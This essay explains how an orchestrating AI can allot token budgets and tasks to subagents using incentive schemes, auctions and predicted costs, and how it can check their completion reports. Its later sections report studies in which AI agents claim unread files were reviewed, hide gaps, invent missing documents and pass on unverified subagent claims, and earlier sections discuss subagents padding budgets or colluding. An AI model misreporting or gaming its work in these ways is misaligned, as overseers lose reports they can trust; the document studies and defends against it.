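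The orchestrator can choose the rates based on what tokens are worth to it at different times. Weitzman recommends setting *b* in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, *a* to the value of an unexpected one, and *c* to the loss when an expected unit fails to arrive. A token that B returns at the end of the job is worth less than one the orchestrator could have given to A at the start. A token that B demands beyond its forecast may have to come from another subagent's share, so the orchestrator loses more by supplying it.

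One weakness of the scheme is that a risk-averse enterprise promises less than the formula implies. Another is that an enterprise about to miss its promise will work harder if the extra effort costs less than the penalty. Weitzman considered this second effect an advantage because it makes promises more dependable. But a subagent could stay within its token forecast by skipping tests, so the orchestrator would also have to check the quality of the work.

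Evidence that such schemes work on people is mixed. Stevens describes experiments with pay schemes designed to reward truthful budgets most. In one experiment, the schemes reduced slack only when the superior didn't already know the subordinate's ability. In another, they significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral people. Weitzman reserved judgment on the Soviet scheme and noted reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it.

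Points affect a subagent's forecasts only if its training or prompt makes it try to earn them. Even then, points can't supply knowledge it lacks, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the cost ranges agents gave before starting work were often wrong. An orchestrator with 19 past tasks on record can calculate the quantile itself without offering A a bonus. The Soviet formula would be more useful when the subagent knows something about the task that the record doesn't show.

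### The ratchet effect

Planners often use this year's results to set next year's target, a tendency Weitzman calls the ratchet principle. This gives an enterprise a reason to hide how well it could do.

Suppose planners pay a factory 1,000 for meeting a target of 100 units, plus 7 for each unit above the target and minus 13 for each unit below. The factory could produce 120 units this year and 110 next year. If it produces 120 this year, it earns 1,140, but the planners raise the target to 120. Next year it falls ten units short and earns 870, for a total of 2,010. If it produces only 100 this year, it earns 1,000 and the target stays at 100. Next year it earns 1,070, for a total of 2,070. The factory earns 60 more over the two years by holding back, while the economy gets 20 fewer units.

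The Soviet bonus reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Planners were supposed to fix the rates and initial targets for five years at a time, so a factory had to wait longer for a good result to count against it. Weitzman's formula assumes that the enterprise thinks only about the current period.

One experiment that Stevens describes seems to favor ratcheting. Chow and colleagues (1991) set a minimum budget from participants' past performance, and this reduced slack as effectively as a pay scheme that rewarded truthful budgets. But the early experiments lasted no more than three periods, which gave participants little time to learn that good results would raise the minimum.

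The ratchet is harmless for most subagents. Suppose B gets 60,000 tokens and uses 40,000, and the orchestrator gives the next copy 40,000 for a similar task. The first copy has already finished and loses nothing, so it had no reason to waste the other 20,000. An orchestrator can therefore use past results to correct forecasts and set limits without teaching its subagents to hide those results. A ministry or head office can't do this as easily with managers who stay in their jobs for years. The exception is a subagent that is disposed to make later jobs succeed and either persists across jobs or leaves notes for later copies about how the orchestrator sets budgets.

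### When subagents would have a reason to pad

Subagents would have a reason to pad their forecasts if their reward depended on meeting them. Stevens's students earned more by setting themselves low production budgets. Similarly, a subagent trained to finish within its own token forecast would do best by forecasting far more tokens than it needs. The Soviet formula would remove this advantage by reducing the reward for each token the subagent forecasts.

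Training could also recreate the ratchet. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a series of jobs and bases each token allowance on the agent's usage in the previous job. If the training reward covers the whole series, an agent that wastes tokens early gets larger allowances later, and training may reinforce the waste. If the reward covers one job at a time, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent no credit for a larger allowance on the next job. The agent would then waste tokens for this reason only if it was already disposed to influence later jobs and understood how the developer set the allowances.

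Competition for a shared budget could cause padding without special training. Suppose three subagents each need 80,000 tokens, but the orchestrator has only 200,000 and cuts every request by the same proportion. If all three are honest, each gets about 67,000. If one asks for 120,000 and the others stay honest, it gets about 86,000, which is enough to finish, while the others get about 57,000 each. If all three ask for 120,000, each gets about 67,000 again, and the orchestrator can no longer learn from the requests what the tasks need.

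A subagent will pad its request in this way only if it knows or guesses how the orchestrator divides the tokens and has a reason to put its own part ahead of the others. A prompt can supply that reason by telling it to finish whatever happens. A prompt that appeals to the interests of a group may be no safer. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, found that human managers reported less honestly when others shared the benefit of the slack. An orchestrator can weaken the incentive by giving tokens in installments based on the work completed so far, since a large initial request then gains the subagent little. But the orchestrator would have to check that work itself, because subagents would have a reason to exaggerate their progress.

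### Whether agents spend more when they have more

The right cap depends on *s*, the share of its leftover tokens that a subagent uses up (see the table above). The AgentTime experiments with longer working times come closest to measuring *s*, but the agents in them were told to fill the time. An agent that is permitted, but not told, to use 200,000 tokens may stop after 40,000. The runs that Lin and colleagues recorded don't show *s* either, because they had no budget constraint.

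A direct test would give an agent the same tasks under two caps, say 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, and tell it the cap without telling it to use all the tokens. The tasks should normally need far fewer than 100,000 tokens, so that the lower cap doesn't cut runs short. Each task would need many runs under each cap, because token use varies so much between runs of the same setup.

Suppose the agent uses 40,000 tokens on average under the lower cap and 70,000 under the higher one. It has used 30,000 of the extra 100,000, so *s* is roughly 0.3. If it also solves more tasks, at least some of those tokens were useful. Otherwise they were slack, and the formula puts the best cap at about 77% of the task's value. If its average use stays at 40,000, a generous cap wastes almost no tokens, but the orchestrator can't give the reserved tokens to another subagent until this one finishes.

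## Assigning work by bids

When several subagents could do the same task, the orchestrator can ask each to bid its cost and choose the lowest bid. But if the orchestrator pays the winner its bid, the winner gains by bidding more than its cost. The standard remedy in economics is to pay the winner an amount that doesn't depend on its own bid.

### One task

Suppose subagent A would need 40 points to rewrite the online shop's checkout code, B would need 55 and C would need 70, where a point stands for 1,000 tokens. Each subagent submits a bid that the others can't see. The lowest bidder gets the task and receives the second-lowest bid. If all three bid what they need, A wins and receives 55 points, 15 more than it needs.

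A can't gain by changing its bid. Any bid below 55 still wins and brings in 55, while a bid above 55 loses the task and the gain of 15. B can't gain either, because it would have to bid below 40 to win and would then receive 40 for work that costs it 55. A subagent's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so bidding the true cost is best whatever the others do. A rule with this property is called a truthful mechanism. The drawback is that the orchestrator pays 55 for work that costs A 40.

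### Several tasks

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this idea to any number of tasks. It carries the names of three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. The orchestrator finds the assignment with the lowest total reported cost and then pays each subagent *i*:

payment to *i* = (lowest total cost if *i* were absent) − (cost of the other subagents' tasks in the chosen assignment)

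With one task, this gives A 55 − 0 = 55, as before. Now suppose there are two tasks and each subagent has time for only one.

| Subagent | Cost of the checkout code | Cost of the order records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 50 |

A is the cheapest for both tasks, but the best assignment gives A the records and B the checkout code, for a total of 85. Without A, the best total would be 105, with B on the checkout code and C on the records. A therefore receives 105 minus B's cost of 55, which is 50, and gains 20 after its own cost of 30. Without B, the best total would be 90, so B receives 90 minus A's cost of 30, which is 60, and gains 5.

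A's gain is its payment minus its true cost, which equals the lowest total cost without A minus the total cost of the chosen assignment. A can't affect the lowest total without it, and the orchestrator already minimizes the cost of the chosen assignment if A is truthful. If A exaggerated its cost for the records to get the checkout code, it would receive 55 and gain only 15.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) points out that the argument fails if the orchestrator doesn't find the best assignment. Suppose the orchestrator takes the tasks in order and gives each to the available subagent with the lowest reported cost. A then gets the checkout code and gains 15. But if A claims a cost of 60 for the checkout code, B gets that task, and A gets the records and gains 20. A language model that assigns work by judgment may also miss the best assignment.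 The orchestrator should leave this step to a program, which can check every assignment when there are only a few tasks.

### Finishing time and payment after measurement

VCG minimizes total cost, but an orchestrator may care more about how soon the whole job finishes. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied this problem in work published in 1999 and 2001, using machines that report their own running times. Suppose subagent A needs 10 minutes for each of three tasks, while B and C need 11. VCG gives all three tasks to A because that minimizes total working time, so the job takes 30 minutes. It would take 11 minutes if each subagent took one task. With *n* machines, VCG can take almost *n* times as long as the fastest assignment.

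Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no truthful mechanism could guarantee a better ratio than *n* without using chance. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) listed this among the most important open questions in the field, and *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) proved them right. Using chance can improve the guaranteed ratio by a factor of about two. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) proves that no mechanism can guarantee a ratio below (*n* + 1)/2, even if honesty only has to be each agent's best strategy on average. It also describes a mechanism by Anastasiadis and colleagues that comes close to this limit.

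These limits apply when payments depend only on what the machines report. An orchestrator can do better if it can measure how long each machine takes. Nisan and Ronen proposed reimbursing each machine for its measured time and adding a bonus that shrinks as the job takes longer. To set a machine's bonus, the orchestrator calculates the job's finishing time from that machine's measured time and the others' reported times.

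In the example, B and C would need 22 minutes without A, so A's bonus is 22 minus the finishing time in minutes. If A is truthful, each subagent gets one task, the job takes 11 minutes and A's bonus is 11. If A claims to need only 3 minutes per task, the orchestrator gives it all three and expects to finish in 9 minutes. The meter then records 30 minutes, so A's bonus is −8. If A claims to need 25 minutes per task, the orchestrator leaves it out and A gets no bonus.

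The bonus doesn't prevent all waste. A finishes its task a minute before B and C, so it could waste that minute and receive reimbursement for it without reducing its bonus.

### Tasks that may fail

An auction based on cost alone favors cheap subagents even if they often fail. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) illustrates this with a fictional film company that keeps sending its rendering work to a firm called PoorRender because the firm's prices are low. The company then wants to consider each bidder's chance of success, but if it asks bidders for that number, they can misreport it as well as their costs.

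Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to the orchestrator. Subagent A has a 0.8 chance of success and a cost of 30, so assigning it the task is worth 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 on average. Subagent B has a 0.6 chance and a cost of 20, so assigning it the task is worth 40. A simple extension of VCG would pay A the task's expected value, based on A's reported chance of success, minus the 40 the orchestrator could expect from B. Whether or not it succeeded, A would receive 80 − 40 = 40 if it reported 0.8, but 100 − 40 = 60 if it reported certainty.

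*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) solved this by basing the payment on whether the task succeeds instead of on the reported chance of success. If the task succeeds, the winner receives its value minus what the best alternative offers. If the task fails, the winner pays what the best alternative offers. A therefore receives 60 on success and pays 40 on failure. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 − 30 = 10, the difference between the 50 that A offers and the 40 that B offers.

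| Reports | Winner | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | A | 60 | −40 | 10 for A |
| A claims 0.95 | A | 60 | −40 | 10 for A |
| A claims 0.6 | B | 70 | −30 | 0 for A |
| B claims 0.9 | B | 50 | −50 | −10 for B |

A's report doesn't affect what it earns as long as it wins. If B exaggerates enough to win, it should expect to lose 10 on the task. A wouldn't gain by failing on purpose either, because it would save its cost of 30 but owe 40.

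The table also shows that A earns 10 whether it reports 0.8 or 0.95, so although it has no incentive to lie, it has no incentive to be exact. The orchestrator can rely on the bids to choose a subagent, but it shouldn't treat the winning bid as an accurate forecast. It also needs a way to check whether the task succeeded without relying on A's word.

Porter and colleagues note that the gains and losses can be very large, and that an orchestrator able to verify costs can scale them down. It could reimburse A's measured cost of 30 and then apply only a tenth of the original gain or loss, so that A gains 3 on success and loses 7 on failure. A's expected gain falls from 10 to 1, but A still does best by reporting honestly.

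### When payments exceed the value of the job

In the two-task example, the orchestrator pays 110 for work that costs 85. When each part of a job is useless without the other, VCG payments can add up to more than the work is worth. Suppose the new checkout code and the converted order records are worth 100 together but nothing separately. Only A can write the code, at a cost of 30, and only B can convert the records, at a cost of 20. The job can't go ahead without A, so VCG pays A everything the others gain from its presence, which is 100 − 20 = 80. By the same reasoning, B receives 100 − 30 = 70, so the orchestrator pays 150 in total for a result worth 100.

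A better formula can't fix this. Porter and colleagues proved that when the value of one task depends on another, no mechanism can at once always choose the best assignment, make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others do, leave no honest agent worse off, and protect the orchestrator from a loss. They proved the same for tasks that can't start until another has succeeded. Most jobs an orchestrator splits up have such dependencies to some degree, because the parts have to work together.

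How much this matters depends on whether the payments are money. An orchestrator that pays 150 for a job worth 100 loses 50 if the subagents belong to other companies and the points are money, but it uses up nothing if the points exist only in a training reward.

### What a payment means to a subagent

The proofs assume that every agent tries to maximize its payment minus its cost. Payments, like the points in the Soviet scheme, can affect a subagent's bids if its training or prompt makes it try to earn them. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), the prompt gives each agent the goal of maximizing its total earnings, and clients choose agents by price and reputation. Payments can also affect bids through selection. If a company hires out an agent and adjusts it whenever the agent loses money, the agent's bids may come to reflect its costs even though it has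 no interest in money.

Costs also have to matter to the subagent. The orchestrator usually pays for the tokens, so a subagent that wins a task by bidding too low loses nothing. To change that, the orchestrator would have to subtract the metered cost from whatever score the subagent is trying to raise.

VCG also assumes that agents bid separately. If A and B cooperate in the one-task auction, B can raise its bid from 55 to 70 without losing anything, and A then receives 70. Copies of one model could do this without exchanging messages if each expects the others to reason as it does. They would also need a reason to care about one another's payments, such as a reward shared by the whole group. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion among VCG's known weaknesses.

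An auction among copies may also reveal little, because copies have the same expected costs unless they have different tools or have read different files. Agents from different companies are more likely to have costs that the orchestrator can learn only from bids.

### Bidders that don't know their costs

A subagent can't report a cost it doesn't know, even if it has every reason to be honest. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) measured how much this matters by asking six models to forecast their chance of success and token use on 93 programming tasks, then calculating what each model would have bid.

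Each simulated auction had one model and a random price between $0 and $1. The model won if its bid was below that price. It then received the price if it solved the task and paid a $2 penalty if it didn't. Its bid was the price at which it would expect to break even:

bid = (token cost + $2 × chance of failure) / chance of success

Bidding this amount is the best policy for a model whose forecasts are right. The table shows three of the six models. The last column shows what each model would have earned with perfect forecasts of which tasks it could solve.

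| Model | Stated and actual success | Forecast and actual tokens | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77%, 81% | 14,774, 35,820 | 28% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93%, 81% | 1,801, 55,969 | 85% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63%, 81% | 2,909, 25,036 | 5% | $0.006 | $0.385 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini succeeded equally often, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions. GPT-5.2 stated a 63% chance of success, which puts its bid at about $1.16 before any token cost, above the highest possible price. Using its actual success rate would have given a bid of about $0.48. All six models also underestimated their token use, as agents did in the studies of cost forecasts above.

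Fradkin and Krishnan then told each model its past success rate, average forecast and typical token error. Calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The models had a better idea of how often they succeeded overall, but they still couldn't tell which tasks they would fail.

In a live version, the six models bid for 50 tasks, and a failed task went to a different model for a second attempt. The market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in a repeat under nominally the same conditions. A single model that read the task descriptions and assigned the work itself solved 27. Because the market's two runs differed by six tasks, these results can't show which method is better. But they give no sign that bidding improved the assignments, and in the weaker run Gemini's overconfident bids won it work that other models would have done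 better.

### The claim that prompts break VCG

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) presents a theorem that VCG fails for language models because their preferences depend on their prompts. The theorem assumes that an agent prefers outcome *a* to *b* under one prompt and *b* to *a* under another. Guo concludes that, whatever the payments, an agent can gain under some set of prompts by reporting the preferences that a different prompt would have given it.

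The proof uses the wrong payment formula. VCG charges an agent for the loss it causes others, but Guo's formula reverses the two terms, so it charges the agent for the benefit it brings them. Suppose an agent values *a* at 10 more than *b*, and the others together value *a* at 15 more than *b*. Under Guo's formula, the agent pays 15 more if the outcome is *a*, so it gains 5 by pretending to have a strong preference for *b*. Under the actual VCG rule, the agent pays 15 less if the outcome is *a*, so it would lose 25 by telling the same lie.

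With the correct formula, an agent could gain by lying only if the lie led to an outcome with a higher total value than the one VCG chose, and VCG already chooses the highest. So the theorem is false as stated. VCG requires an agent to have definite preferences when it bids and to keep them until the work and payment are complete, but those preferences can otherwise vary with the prompt.

That condition can fail in practice. Suppose the orchestrator collects bids with a prompt that stresses economy, and A truthfully bids 40. The orchestrator then tells A to finish the work whatever happens, and A uses 90. A's bid was honest, but it was based on different instructions. An orchestrator can avoid this by using the same prompt for the bid and the work. VCG also takes the prompted preferences as given, so if a rival company prompts its agent to win at any price, a low bid from that agent is truthful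 but gives no information about its costs.

Guo's estimates suggest that prompts rarely reverse a model's preferences. For four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the estimated probability of a reversal was between 1.5% and 3.1%. The same models failed to choose the best move 11% to 19% of the time in games where finding it required looking no more than two steps ahead. So even agents with stable preferences may bid badly because they don't work out that honest bidding is best.

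This is why the remedy Guo recommends is useful even though the theorem fails. The remedy is a mechanism in which the honest choice is obvious at every step. For a single task, the orchestrator can announce a price of 100 and lower it gradually, asking each subagent whether it would still do the work. C drops out at 70 and B at 55, so A gets the task for 55, just as in the sealed auction. But each subagent only has to compare the current price with its own cost, without reasoning about the others' bids.

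### Language models in a VCG auction

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether two models bid truthfully in sealed VCG auctions, running 30 auctions for each model. Three bidders competed to buy one item, and each was given a different value for it in its prompt (40, 65 or 90). The highest bidder would win and pay the second-highest bid.

When all the bidders were copies of Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid 90 every time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid 90 only once, and winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder in all 60 auctions. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of truthfulness doesn't automatically hold for the models that use it.

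The experiment shows less about incentives than this suggests. If the others bid truthfully, every bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65, so Llama 3.1 lost nothing by bidding 75 or 100. Its bids were also only 0.93 below the true value on average, which looks more like carelessness than strategy. Scout may have worked out from the rules that a truthful bid was best, or it may have copied the number in its prompt. Running the same prompts in an auction where the winner pays its own bid could tell these apart, because a bidder that understood those rules would bid less than 90.

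Small errors would matter more if the values were closer together. A bid of 75 from the bidder with a value of 90 would have lost to a rival bidding 85. The models also had their exact values to work from, so the problem that Fradkin and Krishnan found did not arise.

Albayaydh and Zhao also had three agents negotiate how to divide five tasks, with private costs for each task. The agents reached an agreement in only 1 of 24 attempts. All three had to accept the same assignment within six rounds, and the researchers had no transcripts to show what went wrong. An auction avoids this problem because the agents only submit numbers and a program chooses the assignment.

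### Bidding with corrected confidence

Some working systems borrow the auction but leave out the payments. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, describe one in which a planner splits a question into parts and every eligible model states its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can do each part. The software recalibrates this number using past results on similar tasks. It then calculates the model's bid and gives the part to the highest bidder:

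bid = (corrected confidence)^*γ* − *β* × cost

The cost is a number from 0 to 1 based on each model's listed prices and speed, so the models never report it. The exponent *γ*, which is at most 1, reduces differences between high confidences, and *β* sets how much cost counts. Suppose *γ* is 1, one model has a confidence of 0.80 and a cost of 0.9, and another has a confidence of 0.75 and a cost of 0.2. If *β* is 0.001, the first model wins because cost hardly counts. If *β* is 0.1, the second wins by 0.73 to 0.71.

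The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five tests, except for SPIQA, where it shows the percentage of answers above a quality threshold. The baseline in each test is a strong single model.

| Test | Single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
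| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five tests. Correcting the confidence made it better on all five, although the AIME gain was only about one question out of 30. The gain on SciCode was tiny, perhaps because the correction came from competitive programming problems. On MMLU-Pro, half of the improvement came from splitting up the questions, not from the auction.

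The gain was largest on SPIQA because the two models in that test had different strengths. Grok found the right material 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen gave high-quality answers more often. The auction sent 81% of the retrieval work to Grok and the harder reasoning tasks to Qwen.

Agora does not reward models for honesty, so a model with a reason to win work could get around the correction by raising its stated confidence. Payments that depend on success would protect against this only if the model responds to them.

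### Replacing reported costs with predictions

In *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a central program predicts the cost, delay and quality of every possible match between a request and an agent, without asking the agents about themselves at all. After each request, it calculates the actual cost from the token count and price, then updates its predictions. The typical error was about 9% for cost and 10% for delay.

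The predictions take account of which agents handled the earlier messages in a conversation. An agent that handled the previous message still has most of the text in its cache, so it can answer the next one more cheaply. In one test with long conversations, IEMAS took 80% of its input from the cache, compared with 53% for the best alternative, and its average cost was 27% lower than the cheapest alternative's. Its cost was 3% higher than the cheapest alternative's in another test and 16% lower in a third.

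IEMAS applies VCG payments to the clients that submit requests. Suppose two clients want the same agent, whose predicted cost is 20. The work is worth 100 to the first client and 70 to the second. The first client gets the agent and pays 70, which covers the agent's cost of 20 and the 50 of net value that the second client loses. The clients therefore have no reason to exaggerate how much they need an agent. An orchestrator would be a client here, so the payments would give the orchestrator, but not its subagents, a reason to report honestly.

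Liu and colleagues assume that agents are honest about cost, because the central program measures it. The measurement protects against a false forecast but not against wasted tokens. If a token sells for more than it costs to produce, an agent's owner can earn more from longer answers. The only check is that longer answers would raise the agent's predicted cost, and it would start to lose work.

For an orchestrator that runs its own subagents and keeps good records, predicted costs are usually the better choice. They need no payments, and the subagents can't inflate them by misreporting. Bids are more useful when the subagents belong to other companies or know something that the records don't show. Bidding also has to save at least as much as it costs. Agora needs an extra query to every eligible model for every part of a job. In the simulated labor market of *Diagon* (2026), contracts for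 a single task weren't worth the cost of arranging them, so each contract covered ten similar tasks.

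## Checking a report that the work is done

An orchestrator needs to know whether past tasks succeeded before it can correct forecasts, pay for results or release a budget in installments. The easiest way to find out is to read the subagent's completion report, but current agents often report work they did not do.

### Reports compared with the files opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures overclaiming with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. It defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has overclaimed, whatever its reason and even if the rest of its work is correct.

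The agents had to review a collection of files and write a one-page report. The researchers planted defects in each collection.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
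| Check of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan for a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Eight commercial models ran in their own companies' programming tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. All the files in a scenario fit into the context of any of the commercial models, so those agents could have read everything. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to lie. Each model did each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

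Software then identified which files each agent had touched. A file counted as touched if a tool had returned at least one line found only in that file to the main agent or a subagent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. For each incomplete run, Claude Opus 4.8 classified the report by whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review. When Opus classified every report eight times, all eight verdicts matched for 91% of the reports.

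The last three columns of the table are percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
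| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have read everything or because it didn't mention the gap. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 59%, and highest for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 96%. Grok rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, so an orchestrator that looked only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

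In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 modules of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a module doesn't put its contents into the agent's context.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that didn't mention that their review was incomplete missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted it missed the most, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would know that the review was partial. Some of these differences may come from the mix of scenarios. For example, agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to spot.

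Smyth and colleagues built the scenarios to be demanding, with many files, nested folders and defects whose evidence is spread across several places. They developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Simpler collections did not reliably lead agents to overclaim, so the rates don't apply to ordinary delegated work. A subagent with four help pages to update, for example, will probably open all four. But when agents did leave a gap, every model tested hid it more often than it disclosed it.

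### When the agent delegates the reading

Splitting up a large review should make it easier to finish. To test this, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
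| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews | 276 of 600 | 183 of 600 |

Delegation cut the number of misleading reviews by a third, but only because fewer reviews had gaps. The number that admitted a gap fell more steeply, from 66 to 12, so the share of incomplete reviews that didn't admit their gaps rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This gives an orchestrator's user no reason to expect more candor from an agent that delegates. It doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less candid, since the reviews that remained incomplete despite the extra help may have been unusual.

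An agent with subagents can also make a false claim by repeating one. If a subagent claims to have read 40 files but read only 25, the main agent may unknowingly pass on the error. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document it published about the model's testing, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

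### Impossible tasks and ordinary use

The agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their reviews. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents report when they can't finish. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks with a broken tool, a missing file or a file that didn't contain the answer.

When the tool for reading files was broken, agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. In other tasks, the agent had to download a document that didn't exist. In 45% of these cases, it invented the document and saved it without any hint that the contents were made up. GPT-5 always labeled its invented files as synthetic. All the models are from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may be out of date.

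*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behavior in 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, often by claiming that a test or deployment had succeeded when it had not. The researchers didn't count accurate reports, so this figure doesn't show what share of all completion reports were false. It also leaves out false reports that developers missed or fixed without comment.

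Developers objected less often per message over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections between February 2025 and April 2026. The increase was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone, so it may partly reflect a shift from one to the other. Across all kinds of objection, where the log showed how an episode ended, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in 3% of cases and needed the developer to object in 91%. An orchestrator that accepts every report would therefore get few corrections.

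Model developers report the same problem, though at much lower rates. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors found in coding work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate of misbehavior in that card's chart was about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. In a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

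In OverclaimBench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misleading report in 56% of its runs. OpenAI's figure covers several kinds of misbehavior in everyday tasks and counts only what its monitoring flagged, while Smyth and colleagues chose tasks that tempt agents to stop early and checked every report against the log. The rate for an orchestrator's own subagents probably lies between the two, and the orchestrator can measure it only by checking their reports.

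### A form that ties claims to evidence

Suppose subagent B reports that it has checked and converted all 12 of the online shop's order files and that all tests pass. The orchestrator can either believe this or redo much of the work to check it. Checking is easier if B has to fill in a form that gives a status and a numbered log step for each claim.

| Claim | Status | Evidence B cites |
|---|---|---|
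| Checked the format of all 12 order files | Done | Steps 2–10 |
| Converted all 12 files | Done | Step 17 |
| All tests pass | Done | Step 14 |

The form adds perhaps a few hundred tokens to the report. It must also give B a way to report failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value or an excuse in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. None of the nine prompts it audited specified what an agent should do when a tool failed. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold, and software could then search the output for that state.

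A form without such an option could lead agents to conceal more failures. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the share of failures that the agents concealed fell by 23 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still concealed 25% to 50% of failures.

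B also chooses what to write on the form, so it can mark unfinished work as done and cite a step that doesn't support the claim. The orchestrator therefore has to look up the cited steps.

### Comparing the form with the log

Software can do this without a language model. According to its log, B opened one file at each step from 2 to 10, covering 2018 to 2026, but never opened the three oldest. At step 17, it ran its conversion script on all 12 files, so the second claim is true. The tests passed at step 14, but B edited the script at step 16 and didn't run them again. The first and third claims therefore lack support.

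This check uses almost no computation and no tokens, so the orchestrator can run it on every report. It needs a log that B can't edit and that includes the details of each tool call. If B had its own subagents, the check would also need their logs, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect separately because each company's tool stores them differently.

A mismatch doesn't always mean the agent did no work. If B had searched all 12 files for a currency symbol and found none in the oldest three, the search would have covered those three without returning any lines from them. The form should therefore distinguish searching a file from reading it.

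The opposite error is more serious, because a file can appear in the log even if the agent barely looked at it. Of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Agents can also read a defect and miss it, which the log can't show. They reported 83.2% of the planted defects for which they had read all the evidence. In the proof review, some agents approved a faulty proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, as if they were recalling the usual argument instead of reading the one in front of them.

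### Testing the result

The orchestrator now reruns the tests with the final version of the script, and they pass. It also compares the order records before and after the conversion. Both versions have 12,000 records, and the amounts add up to the same total.

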